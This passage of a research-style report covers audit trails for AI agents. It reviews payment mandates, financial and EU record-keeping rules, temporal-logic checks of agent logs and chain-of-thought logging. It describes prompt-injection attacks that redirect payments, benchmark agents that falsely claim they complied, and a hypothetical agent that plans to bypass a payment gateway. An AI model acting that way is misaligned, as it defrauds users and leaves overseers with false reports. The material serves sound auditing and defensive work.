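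In a dispute, the merchant can produce the Checkout Mandate and the payment companies can produce the Payment Mandate. An investigator recomputes the basket's hash and checks that the mandates and receipts match. Since different companies hold these records, none of them can alter the record of the purchase on its own without being detected. AP2 does not specify how long the companies must keep the records, how an investigator obtains them or who bears the loss.

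Most of this was still under development in late 2026. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April that it would develop standards from AP2 and from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what a buyer authorised. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October, but ABC Money reports that the framework had no live integrations. Mastercard is further along. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) describes Shopify's Shop Pay as one of the first large deployments of Mastercard's Agent Pay system, although Mastercard's chief executive said volumes were not yet significant.

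The schemes also cover different things. According to the payments vendor Eco, AP2 does not itself establish who an agent is, but Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does. Even a verified agent may lack authority for a particular purchase. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that iProov, which sells identity checks, raised this problem at a FIDO conference. An agent can show that a customer logged in with a valid passkey without showing that she agreed to the purchase.

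### False entries with valid proofs

The main objection to this cryptography is that it preserves a false entry just as well as a true one, as Dai and colleagues' altered harness showed. The freight company could have written "retailer approves express at $9,000" at 10:09 and published the root a minute later, and every later check would have succeeded. An inclusion proof also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder.

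Publication does limit when an operator can falsify a record undetected. At 10:09, the freight company had no particular reason to expect a dispute over shipment 88. If it recorded the approval honestly and tried to change it after the retailer complained, the published root would expose the change. A company that planned the fraud in advance would escape this check, but it would have to choose which entries to falsify before knowing which ones anyone would question.

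A signature from the other party is stronger evidence. If record 3 had to contain the retailer's signature on "standard at $6,000", the freight company could not have forged an approval for express without the retailer's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly recommend that when one organisation's agent delegates work to another's, a signed token should state the scope of the authority. The other party can sign approvals, orders and receipts, but an internal policy check involves no one outside the firm who could sign it.

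## Whether existing record-keeping rules are enough

The law requires firms in regulated industries to keep certain records, but most of the relevant rules predate language models. Regulators in Britain and the United States maintain that this matters little, because a duty to record an order applies whether a person or a program placed it. Others argue that AI systems need separate logging rules, and the EU has included some in its AI Act.

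In a hypothetical case, a broker's trading agent reads a press release about a pump manufacturer's large new contract and, a minute later, buys 20,000 of the company's shares for a client. The release is forged. The firm has a complete order record, with the share, quantity, price, account and times, but it did not keep the text its agent read. When the share price collapses and the client complains, the firm can prove what it bought but not what information the agent had when it placed the order.

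### One rulebook for people and agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would apply its existing rules to this agent. On 19 October 2026 it published 20 case studies in *AI in financial services* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that they create no new requirements. The case studies apply to tools that a firm built, bought or received as part of another system. Six days earlier, the FCA's chief executive had told a parliamentary committee that his priority was to use the regulator's existing powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

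One argument for this approach is that it holds the firm responsible, so a broker cannot escape a duty by replacing a trader with a model. Another is that the law does not have to define an "agent", which would be hard while the technology is changing. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports this approach over new AI-specific regimes and states that the remaining difficulty is applying the guidance consistently.

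The FCA's findings suggest this difficulty is considerable. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Others deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. All of these firms were already subject to the existing rules. A general duty to have adequate controls does not specify that an engineer must store the text of a news feed, and the engineer may reasonably think the order record is enough. The rules' lack of detail may therefore have contributed to the gaps, even if the firms also failed to follow the rules.

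The FCA is also starting to make requests specific to AI agents. It encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). In a speech on the day of the publication, an FCA official said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A firm that logs only completed payments would have no record of a near-miss such as a payment that a gateway refused. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that the regulator plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

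On 24 November, the FCA added a web page on agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept the agent's payment instructions. A bank that answers these questions at the time of a payment will need to keep the answers so that it can show later that it considered them.

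American regulators take a similar position. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, means its rules to be technology-neutral. Its 2026 oversight report comes close to describing the record that the pump order lacks. In the report's chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, FINRA suggests that monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" and tracking which model version a firm used and when. It also suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions.

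These are suggestions, so a broker that stores no prompts does not break a FINRA rule about prompts. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among the types FINRA's members are exploring, and its disclaimer says the article creates no new requirements. In October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer repeated that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). Yet InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging and audit capabilities as an emerging baseline expectation. A broker without prompt logs may therefore struggle to convince an examiner that it supervised its agent.

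In July 2026, a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers said that neither FINRA nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had set retention requirements specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Existing duties on supervision, communications and records generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

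IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has not settled this question either. Its supervisory toolkit of 25 May 2026 covers AI agents, but Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. A bulletin on Mondaq lists record-keeping among the toolkit's areas of focus. IOSCO will next review how firms handle governance, disclosure, and the record-keeping and reporting of AI systems, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

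The toolkit does distinguish between a "human in the loop", where the system acts only if a person approves, and a "human on the loop", where it acts unless a person objects. An approval gives the firm a record to store, but a supervisor who doesn't object may leave no record, whether or not she was watching. To show that oversight was real in that case, the firm would have to record what it showed her and how long she had to object.

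Technology-neutral rules work best while a person still makes the decision, because an investigator can ask that person why. That is still the usual arrangement. Legal 500 reports that in a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The figures cover only the firms that took part. As more agents place orders themselves, fewer orders will involve a person who remembers the reason.

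### What US rules require of an order

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a US broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep them. For each customer order, the broker must record the terms, the account, the price, and when it received and executed the order. Brokers must keep these records for three years and their main ledgers for six.

Until 2023, a broker that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. The SEC proposed a change in 2021 and adopted it in 2022, so brokers can now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original. This protects the integrity of the record of the pump order, but it doesn't preserve a press release that the firm never stored.

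Rule 17a-4 might still cover the release as a communication, because it requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive in the course of their business. An instruction that a client emails to the agent clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the rule covers a news item that arrives through a data feed, or a prompt that the broker's harness sends to a model, so a cautious broker would keep both.

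The existing rules may come to require less record-keeping, which matters to anyone who relies on them to capture an agent's inputs. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers*, sent to the SEC in October 2025, the industry's trade association, SIFMA, asks the SEC to reduce the range of electronic communications that brokers must retain and to set a uniform retention period of three years. Rule 17a-4 is on the SEC's agenda for 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?*. Investment advisers have their own record-keeping rule, and Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reports that the SEC told the White House in November that it might soon propose to lighten it. None of these changes has been adopted.

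Another rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers the limits within which an agent trades. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to document and preserve their risk controls and supervisory procedures, and the chief executive to certify compliance every year. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* summarises these duties. The preserved records would let an investigator check whether 20,000 shares exceeded the broker's limit for a single order. If the order was within the limit, the controls worked but did not stop the forged release.

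The *Consolidated Audit Trail* is a central database of US orders in shares and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report each step in handling an order, from its receipt or creation, through routing and changes, to its cancellation or execution. Brokers must generally keep the clocks they use for this reporting within 50 milliseconds of NIST's. Because several firms report on the same order, a regulator can compare their reports and notice if one firm left something out, a check that few agent logs have.

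In 2025, the SEC exempted firms from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the database. That change doesn't affect the pump order, because the database was never meant to hold anything from before the order existed.

### Algorithm codes and precise clocks in Europe

The EU's trading rules, known as MiFID II, go further by requiring an investment firm to identify, in each transaction report, the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for the execution. An algorithm gets an identifier, which must be unique for each set of program code or trading strategy. Firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years.

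Knowing which conventional program made a trade explains much of why it was made, but an agent could trade under the same identifying code whether it had read a genuine press release or a forged one. An investigator could use the code to establish that software chose the pump shares, but not to find out what the software had read.

Firms that use trading algorithms must also record when each material change to the software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A new prompt would plausibly count as a material change, although the drafters had ordinary software in mind. The rule is harder to apply to a model that runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may update the model without telling the firm. The FCA's examples of good practice include arranging to see such updates.

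MiFID II also requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. The limit for most other automated trading is one millisecond. The EU replaced the regulation containing these requirements in 2025, as part of wider changes to market data. Precise clocks let a regulator put many firms' orders in sequence, but they help less with an agent, which may spend several seconds producing a reply. For the pump order, the investigator would know the time of the trade to a thousandth of a second but would have no record of when the forged release entered the agent's context.

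European and UK payment law both have a provision closer to the problem. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, her provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used her card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. A bank that accepts payments from customers' agents therefore has good reason to keep evidence of what each customer allowed, such as an AP2 mandate. But the bank could satisfy the provision without knowing what led the agent to pay, because the provision concerns the customer's authority.

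### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act starts from the system rather than the transaction. A high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a firm cannot meet this duty with documentation that people write by hand. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

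- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification.
- Helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after it goes on the market.
- Helping the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor its operation.

Article 12 does not prescribe a log format or require cryptography, so a firm could comply with an unsigned log in plain text. A Help Net Security contributor argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could alter them without detection, and recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold. He is building a tool that does this. His advice is sensible for a firm that expects disputes.

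The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, the kind that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't explicitly require input data for other high-risk systems, so a firm has to decide from the three purposes whether to log them. There is a strong argument that it should, since it would be hard to identify a risky situation from a log that omits the document that caused it. But a firm that wanted to store less could argue that the Act requires inputs only where it names them, as it does for biometric systems.

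Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law. A bank would therefore probably keep an AI log for as long as the related financial record, which may be years.

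For other firms, six months may be too short. An agent can save a false claim to its memory in January and act on it in September. By then, the firm may have deleted the log of where the claim came from. The words "under their control" could also exclude some records. If a deployer rents an agent from a software company, the deployer may hold only the requests and results, while the company holds the record of the context.

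### Which agents the Act covers, and when

Help Net Security tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". This is doubtful for agents that trade or pay invoices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's credit, filtering job applications, deciding on public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency calls, but not buying shares or paying suppliers. The pump agent and an agent that pays invoices would therefore normally fall outside Article 12, regardless of how much money they move or how little supervision they have.

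The AI Act's logging duty depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts, which limits how well the Act addresses the problem of agents. A fairly simple program that scores loan applications must keep logs, while an agent that spends a company's money may not have to.

The duties do not yet apply even to the high-risk systems they cover. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

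The delay also gives standards bodies more time to finish the technical detail. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers AI logging and human oversight, and the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers AI system logging. Neither was complete when Help Net Security reviewed them in spring 2026. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following an individual's Internet-Draft, such as Sharif's, creates no such presumption.

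If the finished standard requires logs to include a system's inputs, it could settle the question that Article 12 leaves open. For now, a bank that builds a credit agent has to choose which fields to log and may need to change them later.

### Power grids and industrial control

The logging rules for electricity systems are mostly about intruders. In North America, the reliability standard CIP-007 requires operators of important grid systems to log successful logins, failed logins and malicious code, and keep the logs for at least 90 days. A related standard, CIP-010, requires the same operators to authorise and document changes to a system's baseline configuration, such as its installed software and open network ports.

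A newer standard, CIP-015, adds monitoring of traffic inside an operator's protected networks. US regulators approved it in June 2025, and the first compliance deadlines fall in 2028. Operators will have to keep data on activity they judge anomalous and protect that data from deletion.

Suppose an agent in a control centre reads a false maintenance note and, using its valid account, takes a healthy power line out of service. The security log would show a successful login. The network monitoring might show nothing unusual, since the agent sent an ordinary command from its usual machine. The control system would probably record the switching, as it would for a human operator. None of these rules would require the utility to keep the false note. If investigators took four months to suspect the agent, the utility might also have deleted the login record.

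The AI Act would help more here than with the pump order. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent with that role on a European grid will need Article 12 logs from December 2027, but an agent that restarts databases for an online shop won't.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI, including language models and agents, in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and ensure that equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The principles are voluntary, and they do not specify how long a utility should keep records or which fields to log.

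### The order without its inputs

The broker could pass most of these tests with the press release missing.

| Rule | What the investigator gets | Would it reveal the missing input? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | A protected record of the order for three years | Only if the release counts as a business communication |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The order's path through brokers and exchanges | No |
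| MiFID II | The algorithm's code, precise times and a history of software changes | No, but the code shows that software made the decision |
| FINRA and FCA duties on supervision and governance | The firm's account of how it controlled the agent | Probably, once an examiner asks what the agent had read |
| FCA reporting of AI failures and near-misses | A report, if the firm recognises a significant failure | Possibly, while the firm investigates |
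| AI Act, Article 12 | No logs, because this use is not on the high-risk list | No |

The rules on orders leave a gap because they were written to show whether a broker handled an order properly, and an agent's order can be handled properly from the moment it exists. The general duties on supervision would expose the gap, but only when somebody asks, which is likely to be after the client has lost money. By then the text the agent read may be unrecoverable. The news service might still have a copy of the forged release, but that would not prove the agent had read it.

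The regulators are right that existing rules make the broker responsible for the order, but those rules may not leave enough evidence to explain it. A separate AI law does not guarantee that evidence either. If the same agent assessed loans instead of buying shares, Article 12 of the EU AI Act would apply from December 2027. A supervisor could then argue that logs without the applicant's documents cannot serve the Act's purposes, but the bank could contest this until a standard or a court settled it.

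A narrower rule would fit the case better than either approach does now. Regulators could require a firm that lets an agent place orders or make payments to keep the material the agent had in its context, with its source and time, for as long as the firm must keep the record of the transaction. FINRA's suggestion about prompt logs already covers most of this and would only need to be made mandatory. To stay technology-neutral, the rule could apply to any automated system whose decisions depend on text from outside the firm. An examiner who opened the record of the pump order would then expect to find the press release attached, and would notice at once if it was missing.

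## Whether the records can show that a rule was broken

A firm that keeps its agent's records can test them against its own rules. In an *offline check*, a program reads the stored events, compares them with a rule and lists any violations, without running the model again.

The agent's own report is no substitute for the records, as the misleading work reports described earlier showed. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with the agent claiming it had complied.

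Checking only the outcome can also miss a violation. *τ-bench* (2024) scores agents on simulated customer-service tasks, using the final contents of a database and the agent's messages to the customer. An agent can earn full marks even if it issues a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail runs on the benchmark's successor. In 17 of them, the agent accessed product data before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs still got full marks. The violation showed only in the order of events, because the database ended up correct.

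### From a rule to a formula

Suppose a firm's agent may take no irreversible action without an earlier approval for that object. *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events, can express this rule:

□ ∀o (irreversible(o) → ◆ approved(o))

Here □ means "at every point in the log", ∀o means "for every object o", and ◆ means "at some point so far". The formula means that whenever the agent takes an irreversible action on an object, the log must already contain an approval for that object.

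In an invented example, a manager approves the deletion of one old backup, and the agent deletes two.

| Event | Approval must match the object | Any approval in the run will do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager approves deleting backup 14 | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
| Agent deletes backup 14 | Passes | Passes |
| Agent deletes backup 15 | Violation | Passes |

Even the stricter version does not count how often the agent uses an approval. An agent with one approval for a $500 transfer could make the transfer twice and still comply, so payments also need a lasting count of uses, like the one in CapLease.

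Firms can run the check with an existing program, MonPoly, which Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (2017). It takes three files: a list of event types and their fields, a formula, and a log. MonPoly searches the log for violations of the rule, in this case irreversible actions with no earlier approval, and reports when each one happened and which object it involved.

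Turning raw tool calls into events is harder. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this by looking for certain words in the tools' names. One recorded run contained four calls: "search_db", "read", "confirm_for_deletion" and "delete". The program ignored the first two, treated the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action, and so found no violation. But the name "confirm_for_deletion" does not show who confirmed the deletion, or whether anyone other than the agent did.

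Word matching also caused mistakes. The team's first list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge". The word "Slack" contains "ack", so when an agent invited someone to Slack, the program counted the invitation as an approval and ignored every later violation in that run. Correcting the list raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. A firm that knows its own tools would do better to label each one by hand than to rely on word matching.

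### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recordings that other teams had published. The rules require approval before an agent destroys something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out, or operates or reconfigures a device. In these tests, any earlier approval in the same run was enough to satisfy a rule, as in the last column of the backup example.

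The recordings came from three collections. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks and 629 security cases that test whether text planted in an agent's inputs can redirect it. STAC has 483 attack chains, in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. R-Judge has 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recordings | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
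|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The detection rates of about 70% are less impressive than they look because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that money may move only after an approval flags every movement of money. A simple list of risky tool names would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, which often involve payments whether or not there is an attack, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions.

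The rates also depend on how the team sorted the tools into categories. Across four ways of sorting them, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models respond to attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) has since used AgentDojo to test 13 models from six providers. A newer model might resist more of the attacks, but its log would still lack approvals if nobody in the test could give them. The result is therefore mainly evidence about what the logs contain.

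### Two payments with the same three calls

A more precise rule has to use information from earlier in the run. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the other, the inbox contains an email with an instruction to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears only in that email. The agent makes the same three calls in both runs, which differ only in where the payee's account number came from.

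The team therefore wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the same notation as before:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

In GPT-4o's banking runs, replacing the general rule on moving money with the payee rule cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. If those rates held for a firm with 1,000 payment runs, 10 of them fraudulent, the general rule would flag about 8 frauds and 436 legitimate runs, and the payee rule would flag about 7 frauds and 238 legitimate runs. Reviewers would have roughly 200 fewer runs to check but would miss about one more fraud, which may not be worthwhile if the payments are large.

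The size of the improvement is uncertain because the GPT-4o figures come from only 25 harmless banking runs. The general rule flagged 11 of them and the payee rule flagged 6. That reduction of 20 percentage points is well above the median of 8 across 22 models. In 700 pooled harmless banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged and flagged no new ones. The team reports this result as highly statistically significant, but false alarms could not have increased, because the payee rule can only flag transfers that the general rule already flags.

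A similar rule for emails flagged only recipients who had not appeared in the user's directory. It lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

A firm cannot rely on origin labels that its checker reads from untrusted text. In the team's test, the checker accepted a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had issued, which fixed the problem without changing detection or false alarms.

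The payee rule would also flag a first payment to a genuine new supplier. It would flag the earlier $18,400 payment to a changed account, even though a clerk had phoned the supplier, unless the firm extended the rule to accept her verification record. An auditor could not run the rule on a log in Sharif's draft format, which stores the arguments of each call only as a hash.

### Why the approvals were missing

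To find out why the recordings contained so few approvals, Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages as well as the tool names. They also searched 1,980 recorded runs from *τ-bench*, whose policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
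| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and takes no further part, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes. STAC's users do reply, and the team found words granting permission in 39 of the 483 runs. The permission came before the harmful step in only three of those 39 runs, because the attacks work by getting the agent to take that step without going back to the user.

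Recorded conversations can contain approvals if the user has a chance to give them. In 1,039 τ-bench runs, the team found that the customer gave permission before the change, each time in reply to a message in which the agent had made no tool call. Adding an approval field to AgentDojo would achieve nothing without a similar exchange. Likewise, if a company's agent pays invoices overnight with nobody to ask, the approval field will stay empty unless someone approves the batch in advance.

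In many runs, the τ-bench logs still don't settle whether the customer approved a change before the agent made it. The agent made a call that changes something in 88.7% of the runs, and in about four in ten of those the search found no earlier approval. The agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the customer may have agreed in words the search did not recognise. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so the only evidence is the conversation. A firm can avoid this ambiguity by storing each confirmation as its own event, along with what the customer agreed to.

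### Rules about time

Many financial rules depend on dates as well as order. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give the example of a rule that bars customers from withdrawing more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, so MonPoly reports a violation with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. These withdrawals also exceed $10,000 in total, but they are 40 days apart, so he has not broken the rule. Without the dates, the records would not show that only Alice broke it.

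Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for agents, under which a user's consent to export data lasts 24 hours. In their example, the user consents at hour 0 and again at hour 50, and the agent exports data at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flags only the export at hour 48. The team wrote this log themselves because none of the three attack collections contains real timestamps. The test confirms that the rule works as intended, but it does not measure how often agents break such rules.

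Agents make mistakes of this kind. In a pharmacy task from *HANDBOOK.md*, the handbook required a laboratory result no more than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, and the agent missed this even though the date was in the file's name. A short program could have compared the two dates if the log stored them as dates.

Large infrastructure logs can also support checks on rules that involve time. In *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014) used MonPoly to check six rules against two years of logs, containing 26 billion events, from more than 35,000 computers that accessed sensitive resources at Google. One rule limited remote login sessions to 24 hours, and another required each computer to update at least every three days. On 1,000 machines, five of the checks took between two and two and a half hours each, and the check on login sessions took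 nearly 12. The team did not publish the violations because the data was sensitive, but said the checks helped establish when updates had failed on certain types of computer.

The update rule exempted computers that were switched off or disconnected. To apply the exemption, the checker needed each computer to report regularly that it was running and connected. Without those reports, a laptop that was switched off for a week would have appeared to break the rule. If a rule applies only under certain conditions, an agent's log needs similar entries showing whether those conditions held.

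Some timed rules cannot be enforced before an action. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules to check calls before they run and to check finished runs. But if a rule requires an agent to eventually close every file it opens, a violation can be detected only in the finished run. A firm with a gateway therefore still needs offline checks.

Late log entries can also make it hard to tell whether a rule was broken. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) includes a banking rule under which a customer who makes a large transaction may make no others until the bank has reported it. If the entry for the report reaches the checker late, a compliant bank could appear to have broken the rule. The checker should wait for the missing entry before giving a verdict.

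### Twelve fields and the checks they allow

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a log have twelve fields. For each field, the table gives an example of a check that a firm could not run reliably without it.

| Field | What it holds | Check that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | Was the consent still valid? |
| actor | Who or what acted | Did the same person request and approve the payment? |
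| tool | The tool the agent called | Did the agent use a forbidden tool? |
| action | The type of action, such as delete or pay | Did this action need an approval? |
| object | The file, invoice or device concerned | Was the approval for this object? |
| recipient | The payee or addressee | Had the payee appeared before? |
| source | Where a value came from | Did the account number come from a lookup or an email? |
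| approval_id | The approval behind the action | Did someone approve this particular action? |
| session_id | The run to which the event belongs | Was the payee known before this run began? |
| state_before | The condition before the action | Was the payment approved when the agent executed it? |
| state_after | The condition after the action | Did the action change anything it should not have? |
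| trust_domain | The level of trust in the source | Did the value come from a system the firm trusts? |

The attack recordings identify the tool and action. The team could recover the object in roughly a third of AgentDojo and STAC runs, and the recipient in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC runs. None of the recordings has real timestamps, approval IDs, session IDs, before-and-after states or trust domains.

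The state fields matter because the facts can change during a run. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) replays each run and applies the rules to the data as it stood at each call. In its test environment, lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. A checker with only the final figure could wrongly flag a decision that was right when the agent made it.

Kekatos and colleagues argue that the fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. This is too optimistic for the state after the action, which the harness can get only once the tool responds. For a payment, it may have to query the bank.

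The list also lacks a field for the amount, although the team wants each approval tied to the exact payee and amount. It has no identifier that links a call to its result, either. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) shows why that identifier matters. It tested policy checks on 300 of the τ-bench runs, using rules such as a ban on completing certain flight cancellations. Most of the runs reused call identifiers, so the original labels matched some completed actions with unrelated results, and that paper's team had to correct them. A firm should add an amount and a unique call identifier to the twelve fields.

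### Harmful text and unforeseen actions

These checks can compare payees, approvals and times, but they cannot judge what text means. An agent might email a known customer, with a valid approval, and promise a refund that the company does not offer. Every field in the record would still be correct. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm depends on what the text means. The same is true of most unsafe R-Judge records, which include private information, misinformation and bad advice. This helps explain why the five rules caught so few of them.

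Rules also cover only the actions their writers thought of. The 136 STAC attacks that the general rules missed ended in actions outside the five categories, such as changes to a calendar or a spam filter. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses more specific rules, which list forbidden actions, forbidden arguments or protected data for each of 165 business tasks. Agents passed all of these checks in 2,408 of 2,640 trials. An agent that passed avoided everything on its task's list but might still have done other harm.

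Sometimes a log lacks the detail needed to check whether a rule was broken. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, worked with recordings that identified each browser click only by the number of an element on the page. A checker could not tell from these recordings whether the agent had clicked "Save draft" or "Delete account".

Their own method combines rules with a language model. The rules select potentially risky actions, and the model reads the text of each one along with the events before it. This used less than a third as many tokens as having the model read every action, but it missed some harmful runs that the full reading caught. The model can also misjudge the text, so a firm that relies on its verdict should keep the original text for a person to review.

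## Whether the record needs the model's reasoning, and whether a run can be repeated

In a hypothetical case, an agent pays a $6,300 invoice that the supplier has already cancelled with a credit note. The log shows that the agent read the invoice, read the credit note and sent the payment under a valid batch approval. The log does not record why the agent paid anyway. To find out, an investigator might read the text the model wrote before it acted, or give the model the same input again and see whether it pays.

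### What reasoning text can add

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. Here the text might include "the credit note is for a different order", which would point to a misreading, or "the email says to pay in full regardless", which would lead the investigator to examine the email. The tool calls are the same in both cases, but the firm would need a different fix for each.

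Reasoning text can also reveal an intention that never led to an action. Suppose an agent writes "the gateway will block this, so I'll use the bank's website" and then runs out of time. It has made no forbidden call, but its operator would want to know that it planned to bypass the gateway.

Developers themselves use the model's reasoning text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports OpenAI as saying that monitoring it has helped researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding that monitoring.

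Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless leave the model's reasoning out of the Flight Recorder. They cite differences between providers, privacy, intellectual property and the possibility that a provider's contract forbids customers to log the text.

Variation is a problem for automatic checks, but much less of one for a person reading a single disputed run. The privacy objection applies equally to tool arguments, which the Flight Recorder encrypts. The contractual objection is harder to overcome, and a customer may never receive the reasoning text.

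### What providers return

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes. Most of the newer models return an empty field by default. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer cannot read this copy but can store it and send it back so that the model can continue its work. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in its reply may lead to a refusal.

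According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning text of its hosted models but provides optional summaries and encrypted blocks. A reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes missing summaries as expected behaviour for the o3 model under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. Agents need tools, so summaries may be missing from the runs an auditor would care about.

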